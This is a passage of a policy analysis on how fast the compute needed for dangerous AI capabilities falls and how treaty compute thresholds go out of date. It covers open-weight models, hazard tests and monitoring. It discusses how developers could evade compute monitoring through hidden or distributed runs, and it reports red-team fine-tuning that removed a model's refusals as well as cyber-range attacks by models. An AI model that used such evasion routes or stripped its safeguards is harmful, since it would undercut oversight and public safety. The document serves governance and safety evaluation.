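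Past gains of this kind may also be a poor guide to future ones. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM inflates the historical rate, but every model likely to enter a capability tier is already a Transformer or something better. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with a series of mixture-of-experts models that use more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. A treaty body should therefore measure progress from the models that first reached its tiers.

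A compute limit might change which methods developers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. But it also suggests that a lasting constraint on compute, such as a treaty would impose, could lead researchers to develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

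Better data may already favour small runs. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They paired representative training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP on each combination they tested. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while updating the recipe cut it by 3.7. Updating both cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would suggest.

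Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models have spare capacity and need more text than strict filtering leaves. If so, gains from better data partly offset the disadvantage that small runs have with architectures, and a treaty body cannot assume that models far below its compute threshold will stop improving. The experiment probably understates overall progress, because it covered only pre-training and fairly easy benchmarks and left out synthetic data, including the distillation data that small models benefit from most.

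### Byrnes's critique and Epoch's response

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the work by Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its proper scaling, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He regards the 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and this would have appeared in the regression as continuing progress.

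Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it and cost $73 to train. He tentatively divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more efficiently, and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP needed, and his estimates for these imply a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the rate Patel and Han measured in their small models.

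Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected. Gundlach replied that his paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023 and that he considers several later ones important. Another reader objected that Byrnes treats reasoning training and similar methods as impossible to express as efficiency gains, even though a small model with them can match a larger one without them. This objection is decisive for a treaty, because the tier depends on what the model can do, whatever kind of improvement made it possible. Byrnes's low figure is a reasonable estimate of one component of progress, but it should not be used as a catch-up rate.

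In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts much of the criticism. He finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He attributes much of the measured gain to data and to changes whose benefits grow with scale, but doubts that either fully explains the numbers. He keeps his estimate at tenfold because it covers all training, including post-training. A comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 supports a lower figure. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute needed falls two- to fivefold a year.

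### Choosing a rate for a treaty

No later estimate has settled the overall rate. Epoch AI's research list, which has entries up to September 2026, includes no newer estimate of it, and *The Closing Window* still gave a range of threefold to sixtyfold in August. The table shows what each estimate covers.

| Estimate | Gains it covers | Annual fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
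| Single capability scale, Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, distilled models excluded | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Cheapest model at each score, MIRI | Catch-up, including distillation and post-training | 16-fold (median) to 57-fold (mean) | 3 to 2 months |
| Prices, as given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| Extrapolated experiments, Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture and scaling, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
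| Small training runs, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Training recipes and public data, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Best guess, Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

Of these methods, only tracking the lowest-compute model at each score measures what a treaty body needs to know, but its results are among the noisiest. Its median of 16-fold a year is more trustworthy than its mean, though probably still too high because developers tune models to benchmarks. Threefold is too low because it leaves out post-training and most distillation, and Shah agreed with Scher on this despite his other objections. Tenfold is therefore a sensible working figure for general ability, provided the body also plans for twofold and fiftyfold.

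The recent rate may include one-off gains. At a score of 15, Scher's line covers 28 months and shows the compute needed falling 11-fold a year. If reasoning training contributed a one-time tenfold reduction, the other gains reduced compute only about fourfold a year. The catch-up rate could drop to that level if no comparable gain follows, or stay high if developers keep finding similar gains.

These figures all describe general ability or ordinary academic tests. As with the saving from distillation, nobody has published a catch-up rate for a listed hazard, and the rate for a narrow skill could be faster or slower than the general one. A treaty body could measure it by recording the least compute any tested model has used to reach each tier, and updating that record whenever a model that used less compute passes the same test.

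## Setting the compute line and calculating when it goes out of date

A drafter who sets the compute line at the amount that first produced a listed capability will miss the next developer, who needs less. The line has to start lower, and the catch-up rate determines how long it stays low enough. If the first model with a capability took C0 FLOP, and the least compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then t years later a developer needs

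required compute = C0 / g^t

Call the factor by which the line is below C0 the margin, k. The required compute falls to the line after

t = ln k / ln g

years. From then on, a developer with the best known methods can train a model in the tier without triggering the presumption.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the first model to reach a capability tier was trained with 10^26 FLOP and the compute line is at 10^25, a tenfold margin. At a catch-up rate of threefold a year, the margin lasts ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. The table gives results for other rates in the published range and for lower lines.

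| Catch-up rate per year | Line at 10^25 FLOP (margin of 10) | Line at 10^24 FLOP (margin of 100) | Line at 10^23 FLOP (margin of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Lowering the line by another factor of ten always adds the same amount of time before it goes out of date, so at the faster rates of progress even a very low line does not last long. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. These four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold difference equals 6.3 years of progress at threefold a year and 2.5 years at 16-fold.

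The threefold rate comes from studies of pre-training and leaves out distillation. If distilling the first capable model gives a developer a one-off fivefold saving in compute, the margin shrinks from tenfold to twofold and lasts about 8 months instead of 2.1 years. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates come from data that include distilled models, so applying the saving to them would count it twice. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate, so a cautious drafter could apply the saving there too, which would leave a little under 5 months.

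Fivefold is a guess about broad ability. If the saving on one hazardous skill is a hundredfold, a line at 10^25 has no margin at all for that tier once a developer has access to the teacher. A drafter can allow for this by working backwards from the time the line should last:

k = d × g^T

Here T is that time in years and d is any one-off saving that g does not already include. A line that should last 18 months needs a margin of about 32 at the tenfold working rate, which puts the line at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 16-fold rate puts it at 1.6 × 10^24 and the 60-fold rate at 2 × 10^23. The threefold rate with a fivefold distillation saving gives 4 × 10^24, close to the tenfold result. The choice between those two methods therefore matters little over 18 months but would matter more over five years.

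All of this depends on C0, which nobody knows until a model reaches the tier. Before then, the body knows only the size of the largest runs that did not reach it. Even afterwards, C0 may be misleadingly high if the first developer was inefficient, so the body should recalculate the margin whenever another developer reaches the tier with less compute.

### The limit set by unmonitored hardware

Lowering the line works only while the authority can see the training runs near it. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. It takes an H100's speed as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Chips in a real training run reach only part of their peak speed, so assume 40%, and assume the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

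16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP

MIRI says the same chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but this assumes they run at full speed throughout. At 40% of full speed, they would take five years.

A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will fit on this hardware once it needs about 2,000 times less compute. That takes 6.9 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, 4.3 years at sixfold, 2.7 at 16-fold and 1.9 at 60-fold. Other proposals would leave larger clusters unmonitored, so the capability would fit on unmonitored hardware sooner. Two of these proposals, in *How to Catch a GPU*, start licensing or monitoring at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

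| Largest unmonitored cluster | Compute in 90 days at 40% use | 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.9 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10^17 FLOP per second | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 10^18 FLOP per second | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |

Developers have to use a monitored data centre for runs above the limit, and the authority can compare the compute they declare with the chips' records. The authority learns of a smaller run only if the developer declares it or somebody reports it. A compute line set below the limit would still bind companies that obey the law without inspection, and their declarations would be useful. But it would do nothing about developers who want to hide their runs, and those are the developers a treaty on biological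 weapons or cyberattacks most needs to reach.

The parties could lower the cluster limit instead of the line. Halving it to eight chips would keep the line useful for about 8 more months if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3 months at 16-fold and 2 months at 60-fold. Inspectors would also have to track far more small installations. A developer could cancel the gain by running for 180 days instead of 90, or could spread one run over several permitted clusters. Twenty clusters of 16 chips could together perform about 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if they could train efficiently over the internet. *The Closing Window* suggests countering such distributed training by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers check for suspicious traffic, although a competent adversary might evade those checks.

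According to the same paper, governance based on compute will probably end when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip with a tenth of an H100's speed could perform 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would reach that level after about 12 years if the compute required fell threefold a year, but in less than 5 years if it fell 16-fold a year. One reader of MIRI's post thinks that even superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, and concludes that a plan should not depend on a limit that low because nobody could enforce it. That figure is speculation, but the conclusion applies to any tier whose required compute has fallen below the hardware limit. From then on, the treaty has to rely on other means, such as controlling access to the materials for a weapon.

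### Harmless models above the line

A compute line also goes out of date in the other direction, by covering more and more models that belong in no tier. Part of this growth would happen even with a fixed line, because budgets are rising. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median rises from 7 to 81 over the same period. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the method's intervals, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

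Many of the additional models would be flagged correctly. Once the compute required to reach the tier has fallen below a fixed line, a general model that is above the line and uses current methods is probably in the tier. The false alarms are models that use compute inefficiently and models of other kinds, such as video generators.

A falling line adds many more false positives. Suppose the authority keeps the line at a tenth of the least compute needed for a tier, and the catch-up rate is tenfold a year. A developer whose methods are one year behind the best needs ten times the least compute to reach the tier, which is a hundred times the line. Every model this developer trains with compute between the line and that amount will trigger the presumption without being in the tier.

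Kumar and Manning's forecast allows a rough estimate of how many new models would be above the line. In a typical year, about 7 new models are within a factor of three of the largest training run to date, 15 within a factor of ten and 23 within a factor of thirty. Each further factor of ten therefore adds about 15 models a year. If the line falls tenfold a year while the largest run grows fourfold, the range between them widens by a factor of 40 each year, and the number of new models in it rises by about 24 every year. The true increase would be larger, because the forecast uses an Epoch AI database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it cost more than $1 million or has over 1,000 citations. At MIRI's prices, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs only about $100,000, so most models of that size are never added to the database.

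An authority that can run only a few thorough trials a year could not keep up with this. It would need a quick way to rebut the presumption for most models near the line and have to save the expensive tests for models with suspicious results.

### Four kinds of line

The simplest line is a fixed number, as in the AI Act and California's SB 53. Developers know in advance whether a planned run will cross it, and negotiators have to agree on it only once. But if the line is set at a tenth of the training compute of the first capable model, the most efficient new capable models will fall below it within about two years at the slowest rate in the table of margins, and within a year at the two fastest.

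A treaty could instead schedule a fall in its own text, dividing the line by a factor s every year. The margin then lasts

t = ln k / ln (g / s)

years, and it never runs out if s is at least as large as g. With a tenfold annual fall, a starting margin of ten would last 4.9 years at a true catch-up rate of 16-fold, and 1.3 years at 60-fold. The line itself would reach the hardware limit for 16 chips after 2.3 years. The schedule's weakness is that it continues whether or not progress does. If the true rate is threefold, then after two years the line is at 10^23 FLOP while the tier still requires 1.1 × 10^25, and a margin of ten has become a margin of 111, with all the false alarms that this causes.

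The body keeps an indexed line at a set fraction of the least compute any tested model has needed for the tier. This is the only kind of line that responds to what developers achieve, but it is always late, because the body has to find the efficient model, test it, confirm its compute and publish a new line. If these steps take a year, the required compute falls by a factor of g before the line changes. A margin of ten covers that delay at threefold or sixfold a year but not at 16-fold. If the steps take six months, the required compute falls by the square root of g, which is 4 at the 16-fold rate and 7.7 at the 60-fold rate, and a margin of ten covers both. Halving the delay therefore has the same effect as lowering the line a lot, without covering more harmless models.

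The last kind of line is set relative to the largest training run. A regulator could, for example, cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. However, the line would rise about fourfold a year while the compute needed for a fixed capability tier falls by a factor of g. The compute needed for the capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would therefore meet the line after ln 10 / ln (4g) years, sooner than under a fixed line.

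| Kind of line, starting at 10^25 FLOP | 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| Scheduled tenfold fall each year | Lasts to the hardware limit | Lasts to the hardware limit | Lasts to the hardware limit | 1.3 years |
| Indexed, six-month delay | Lasts to the hardware limit | Lasts to the hardware limit | Lasts to the hardware limit | Lasts to the hardware limit |
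| A tenth of the largest run | 11 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

The AI Act sets a fixed compute threshold, although its capability standard moves with the frontier. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude that the Commission would have to move the 10^25 FLOP threshold too. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second reason is a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, but they do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do. A treaty should treat the two reasons separately, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold for a fixed tier, whereas cheaper hardware mainly increases the number of models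 the authority has to process.

For listed tiers, an indexed line is the best of the four, with a modest scheduled fall that applies automatically if the parties cannot agree on the measurements. A treaty could also include a relative line to cover the models most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has listed yet.

### How much warning the largest developers give

A low line matters less if governments have time to prepare between the first capable model and the first cheap model that matches it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that governments usually will have that time. In their model, hardware prices determine how much compute a developer gets for its money, and algorithms determine how much performance it gets from that compute. As both improve, a given level of performance requires less investment,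 which they call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the largest investors too.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes three developers who reach a dangerous "Capability X" at different times. A large developer reaches it first. Later, a company with a moderate budget can train a model with the same capability, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large developer has moved on to something more advanced. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many smaller groups can reproduce the capability. They want the leading developers to use this period to warn governments and build defences, such as software that finds security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

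The drift formula gives the length of that period. A developer with 1% of the leader's compute can reproduce the capability after 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, 1.7 years if it improves 16-fold, and 1.1 years if it improves 60-fold. If the smaller developer has a fixed dollar budget and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, as Pilz et al. report for 2006 to 2021, the times fall to 3.2, 1.5 and 1.0 years. This leaves some warning, but at the fastest rate it is about as long as the AI Act gave providers to prepare for its rules on general-purpose models.

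Pilz and colleagues note that the critical period ends immediately if the leader releases its model's parameters or a spy steals them. Distillation can also shorten the period, since a smaller developer can start as soon as it has access to the leader's outputs. If the leader fails to notice the capability, nobody gets a warning. Some hazards may also not appear first in a large general model. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. However, leading developers increasingly keep their best methods secret, which delays everyone else.

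The performance effect also gives only limited reassurance about a fixed tier. A leader with a much better model can help defend against weaker models only where defence is feasible. Pilz and colleagues suspect that attackers may have the advantage in biology, and that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design.

### Whether the leaders' advantage will last

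Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, doubt that large developers can stay far ahead at all. They begin with a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the remaining error above 1.7. The paper then compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, but the leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year.

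The gap between their errors first widens and then narrows. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, although by then the leader is using some 300,000 times as much compute as the small developer. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the gap would peak after about a decade. While the gap is large, a period the paper calls a governance window, a regulator can concentrate on a few developers. Afterwards, limits on compute alone may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous, and the paper suggests that regulators may have to look at data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead.

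The evidence for convergence is weaker than the mathematical argument. In the paper's data, models within a fixed price per token do catch up with the best models, but that price reflects the cost of running a model rather than training it. The data on training, which use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, are inconclusive, and if anything show a constant or growing gap. The argument also assumes that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and his co-authors are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model skills that such text does not contain. Small differences in error can also have large consequences where models compete directly, or where a task has many steps and a mistake at any step makes the whole task fail. These reservations are serious because much recent progress has come from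 reinforcement learning.

The dispute about the gap hardly matters for the compute line, though, because a small developer reaches a fixed tier when its own model is good enough, however far ahead the leader is. On the paper's assumptions, the $1,000 developer needs about ten years to match a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, or four and a half years if algorithms improve 16-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues would expect the same result from their access effect. The disagreement is about how much the leader can help in the meantime, by warning of the next capability and providing better defences against the last one. If the gap closes, that help becomes less valuable, and governments would have to prepare defences that do not depend on having a superior model.

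### Whether to keep a compute line

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that existing compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She objects that compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do, that the relationship between the two changes quickly, and that researchers have a bad record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. No policy that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 has justified the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes much the same case and adds that fine-tuning, which can substantially change a model's risks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

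Hooker's best-known evidence is a set of small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, because Llama was trained on more data. Their developers report about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, which works out to 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The models came out seven months apart. This is fast progress, but a compute line with a tenfold margin would have allowed for it.

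Hooker's point about change is harder to answer. The published catch-up rates of threefold to 60-fold a year imply that the required compute falls by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7 over six months, and between 27 and 216,000 over three years. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP might therefore need between 5 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. No fixed threshold is defensible across that range. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts itself to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. The percentile would keep the workload manageable, but it is another relative threshold, so it can rise when the threshold for a fixed capability tier needs to fall. The index is more promising, although any part of it that depends on test results arrives too late to require security measures before training.

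Heim and Koessler accept most of the facts but draw a different conclusion. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they want to use compute only as an initial filter, a purpose for which they find no better measure, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. They argue that Hooker neglects this limited function and misdescribes the laws that use it. The two-list design has the same structure, and her criticism is strongest against laws in which the threshold alone determines the duties.

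In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and thought later improvements in post-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They suggested a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for such improvements. That now looks too optimistic, because reasoning training alone was later worth about a tenfold increase in compute on some tests, enough to use up the whole buffer. They also recommended leaving post-training out of the compute count because it was usually around 1% of the total, but R1-Zero's reinforcement learning far exceeded that share. Their advice to review the line at least every couple of months looks sounder, since even if the compute required for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, it would only halve in two months.

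They also argue for sometimes raising the line. As algorithms improve, more startups and universities can reach any given capability, and covering them all is expensive. If society learns to cope with a capability, the line can also fall more slowly than the compute needed to reach it, or even rise. A treaty with two lists can handle this more cleanly. If stronger defences make an ability less dangerous, the body can change or remove the capability tier, then set the compute line to match the new tier. Raising the line without changing the tier would only put models that the parties still consider dangerous below the line.

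### MIRI's case for a low line

Scholefield and colleagues found that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than current laws. MIRI is unusual in publishing its reasons for doing so. Its main reason is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also thinks frontier models may already be near some dangerous abilities, since AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models could substantially help novices with biological or chemical weapons. It therefore wants new models to stay below the frontier of late 2025, even though it does not consider that frontier dangerous in the relevant sense.

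A higher line would be easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but MIRI gave this little weight. A reader commented that governments seem to have chosen their much higher thresholds for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis. MIRI agreed that safety analysis was what its post could contribute.

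These estimates support a low line, but even a low line would soon go out of date. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the agreement takes effect would match one that took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote, which is still close to MIRI's intention. At 16-fold a year, it would match one that took between 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure exceeds SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, so the strictest published threshold could permit frontier-level models on the day it takes effect. MIRI anticipated some of this and says negotiators could change the numbers.

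MIRI's plan for the years after that also relies on the draft's restrictions on research and its list of approved techniques, which would include only algorithms older than the agreement. MIRI calls this a gamble that succeeds only if 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the old methods, and 10^22 FLOP is too little even with whatever illicit research produces. Under the drift formula, with a line at 10^24 FLOP and a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, the margin lasts 1.7 years if the catch-up rate stays at 16-fold a year, and 11 years if the research restrictions hold it to 1.5-fold.

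A treaty that uses the line only to raise a presumption could set it as low as MIRI's and burden developers less, because a developer above it would face a test rather than a ban. It would also provide less protection, because it would not change the catch-up rate. At the tenfold working rate, a line at 10^24 FLOP would cover that tier for two years.

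## Finding and testing capable models below the line

Once the compute needed for a tier has fallen below the line, the authority has to find capable models by means other than training compute. On general tests, several models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP already match or beat models that led the field less than a year before them. The evidence that any of them has a hazardous ability a treaty would list is much weaker, partly because the institutes that test the strongest open-weight models do not report the models' training compute.

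### Training compute and test results

| Model | Estimated training compute | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 71.5% on GPQA Diamond |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 71.5% on GPQA Diamond |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 80.1% on GPQA Diamond; below OpenAI's "High" level in biology and cybersecurity, even after worst-case fine-tuning |
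| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Not established | Overall, similar to a leading model released 8 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Not established | Similar to leading models released 6 months earlier overall and 4 months earlier in cybersecurity |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not established | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts |

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models with open weights. Training the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the chips' full 16-bit speed, or 3 × 10^24 at 40% of that speed. The true figure may be lower, because the model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. At that size, 3 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to almost 100 trillion tokens, and OpenAI mentions only "trillions". Under the European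 Commission's rules, compute used to generate private synthetic data would also count, but it would have to more than triple the total to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The smaller model needed just over a tenth as many chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP on the same assumption. It matched the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek-R1 had achieved seven months earlier with about thirteen times as much compute. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, it scored 92.1% against R1's 79.8%. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered R1 but missed a model from the same year that did at least as well on both tests.

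### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The researchers assumed an adversary who could not train such a model from scratch but had the skill, and a budget of at least a million dollars, to train it further. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They tested whether it reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which is close to how a treaty might define its biological tier.

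OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. In OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3, an OpenAI model that was also below "High", by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a later version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

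This is the best public evidence on whether a model with known compute below 10^25 FLOP belongs in a tier of this kind, and the answer in August 2025 was no. But OpenAI was judging its own model shortly before a release it wanted to make. It had also just begun treating its commercial product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, so the gap between the open-weight models and the tier may not have been large. The later open-weight models in the table are considerably stronger, so a result from 2025 doesn't show that they fall below the tier.

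### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Two government institutes have tested the leading open-weight models of 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier. It placed 35 models on a single capability scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, using 16 benchmarks and giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Such an average can hide a shorter lag in one hazardous field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that Chinese model to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of 6 months, but to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of 4 months.

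The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for cybersecurity in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than 7 months earlier. AISI is less confident in the range result because it has few ranges, and it does not extend either figure to other capabilities.

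AISI also warns that the lag could grow. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 was comparable only to models from before those jumps. The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model averaged step 17 on the same range, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The range has no active defenders, so a real network could be harder.

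A treaty might well list that ability, but these results do not show that Kimi K3 or either of the other two would be below a compute line. A lag in months measures when a capability arrived, and a developer who reaches it late may still have used a very large training run. Suppose the leader trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the working rate of a tenfold fall in required compute each year, a developer with the best methods who matched it 4 to 7 months later would still need between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The required compute would not fall to that threshold until about 20 months after the leader's model, though distillation could bring that date forward.

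The developers' published model sizes narrow the possibilities. The table shows how much text each model could train on before its pre-training reached a given line. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the active parameter count for V4 Pro, and *GLM-5* (2026) gives the count for GLM-5, which GLM-5.2 may or may not share. The last model in the table is DeepSeek's most efficient recent one.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP |
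|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 3.4 trillion | 34 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 4.2 trillion | 42 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion (8 billion in some uses) | 10 trillion | 104 trillion |

Since DeepSeek-V3 had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, V4 Pro is almost certainly above a line at 10^24 FLOP. Whether it is also above 10^25 depends on how much more text DeepSeek used and on the size of its reinforcement learning runs. Of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the most likely to be below the line, because few developers have anywhere near 100 trillion tokens of useful text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes its base version as fully on par with V4 Pro's and attributes much of this to better selection of training data. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests of models before post-training, so they can't replace a hazard test, but they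 make it plausible that a model below 10^25 FLOP now comes close to the best open-weight models of a few months ago.

### Small models on ordinary computers

Two further studies measure how small a computer can be and still run a capable model. Because they count the size of the finished model, they are only indirectly relevant to a threshold on training compute.

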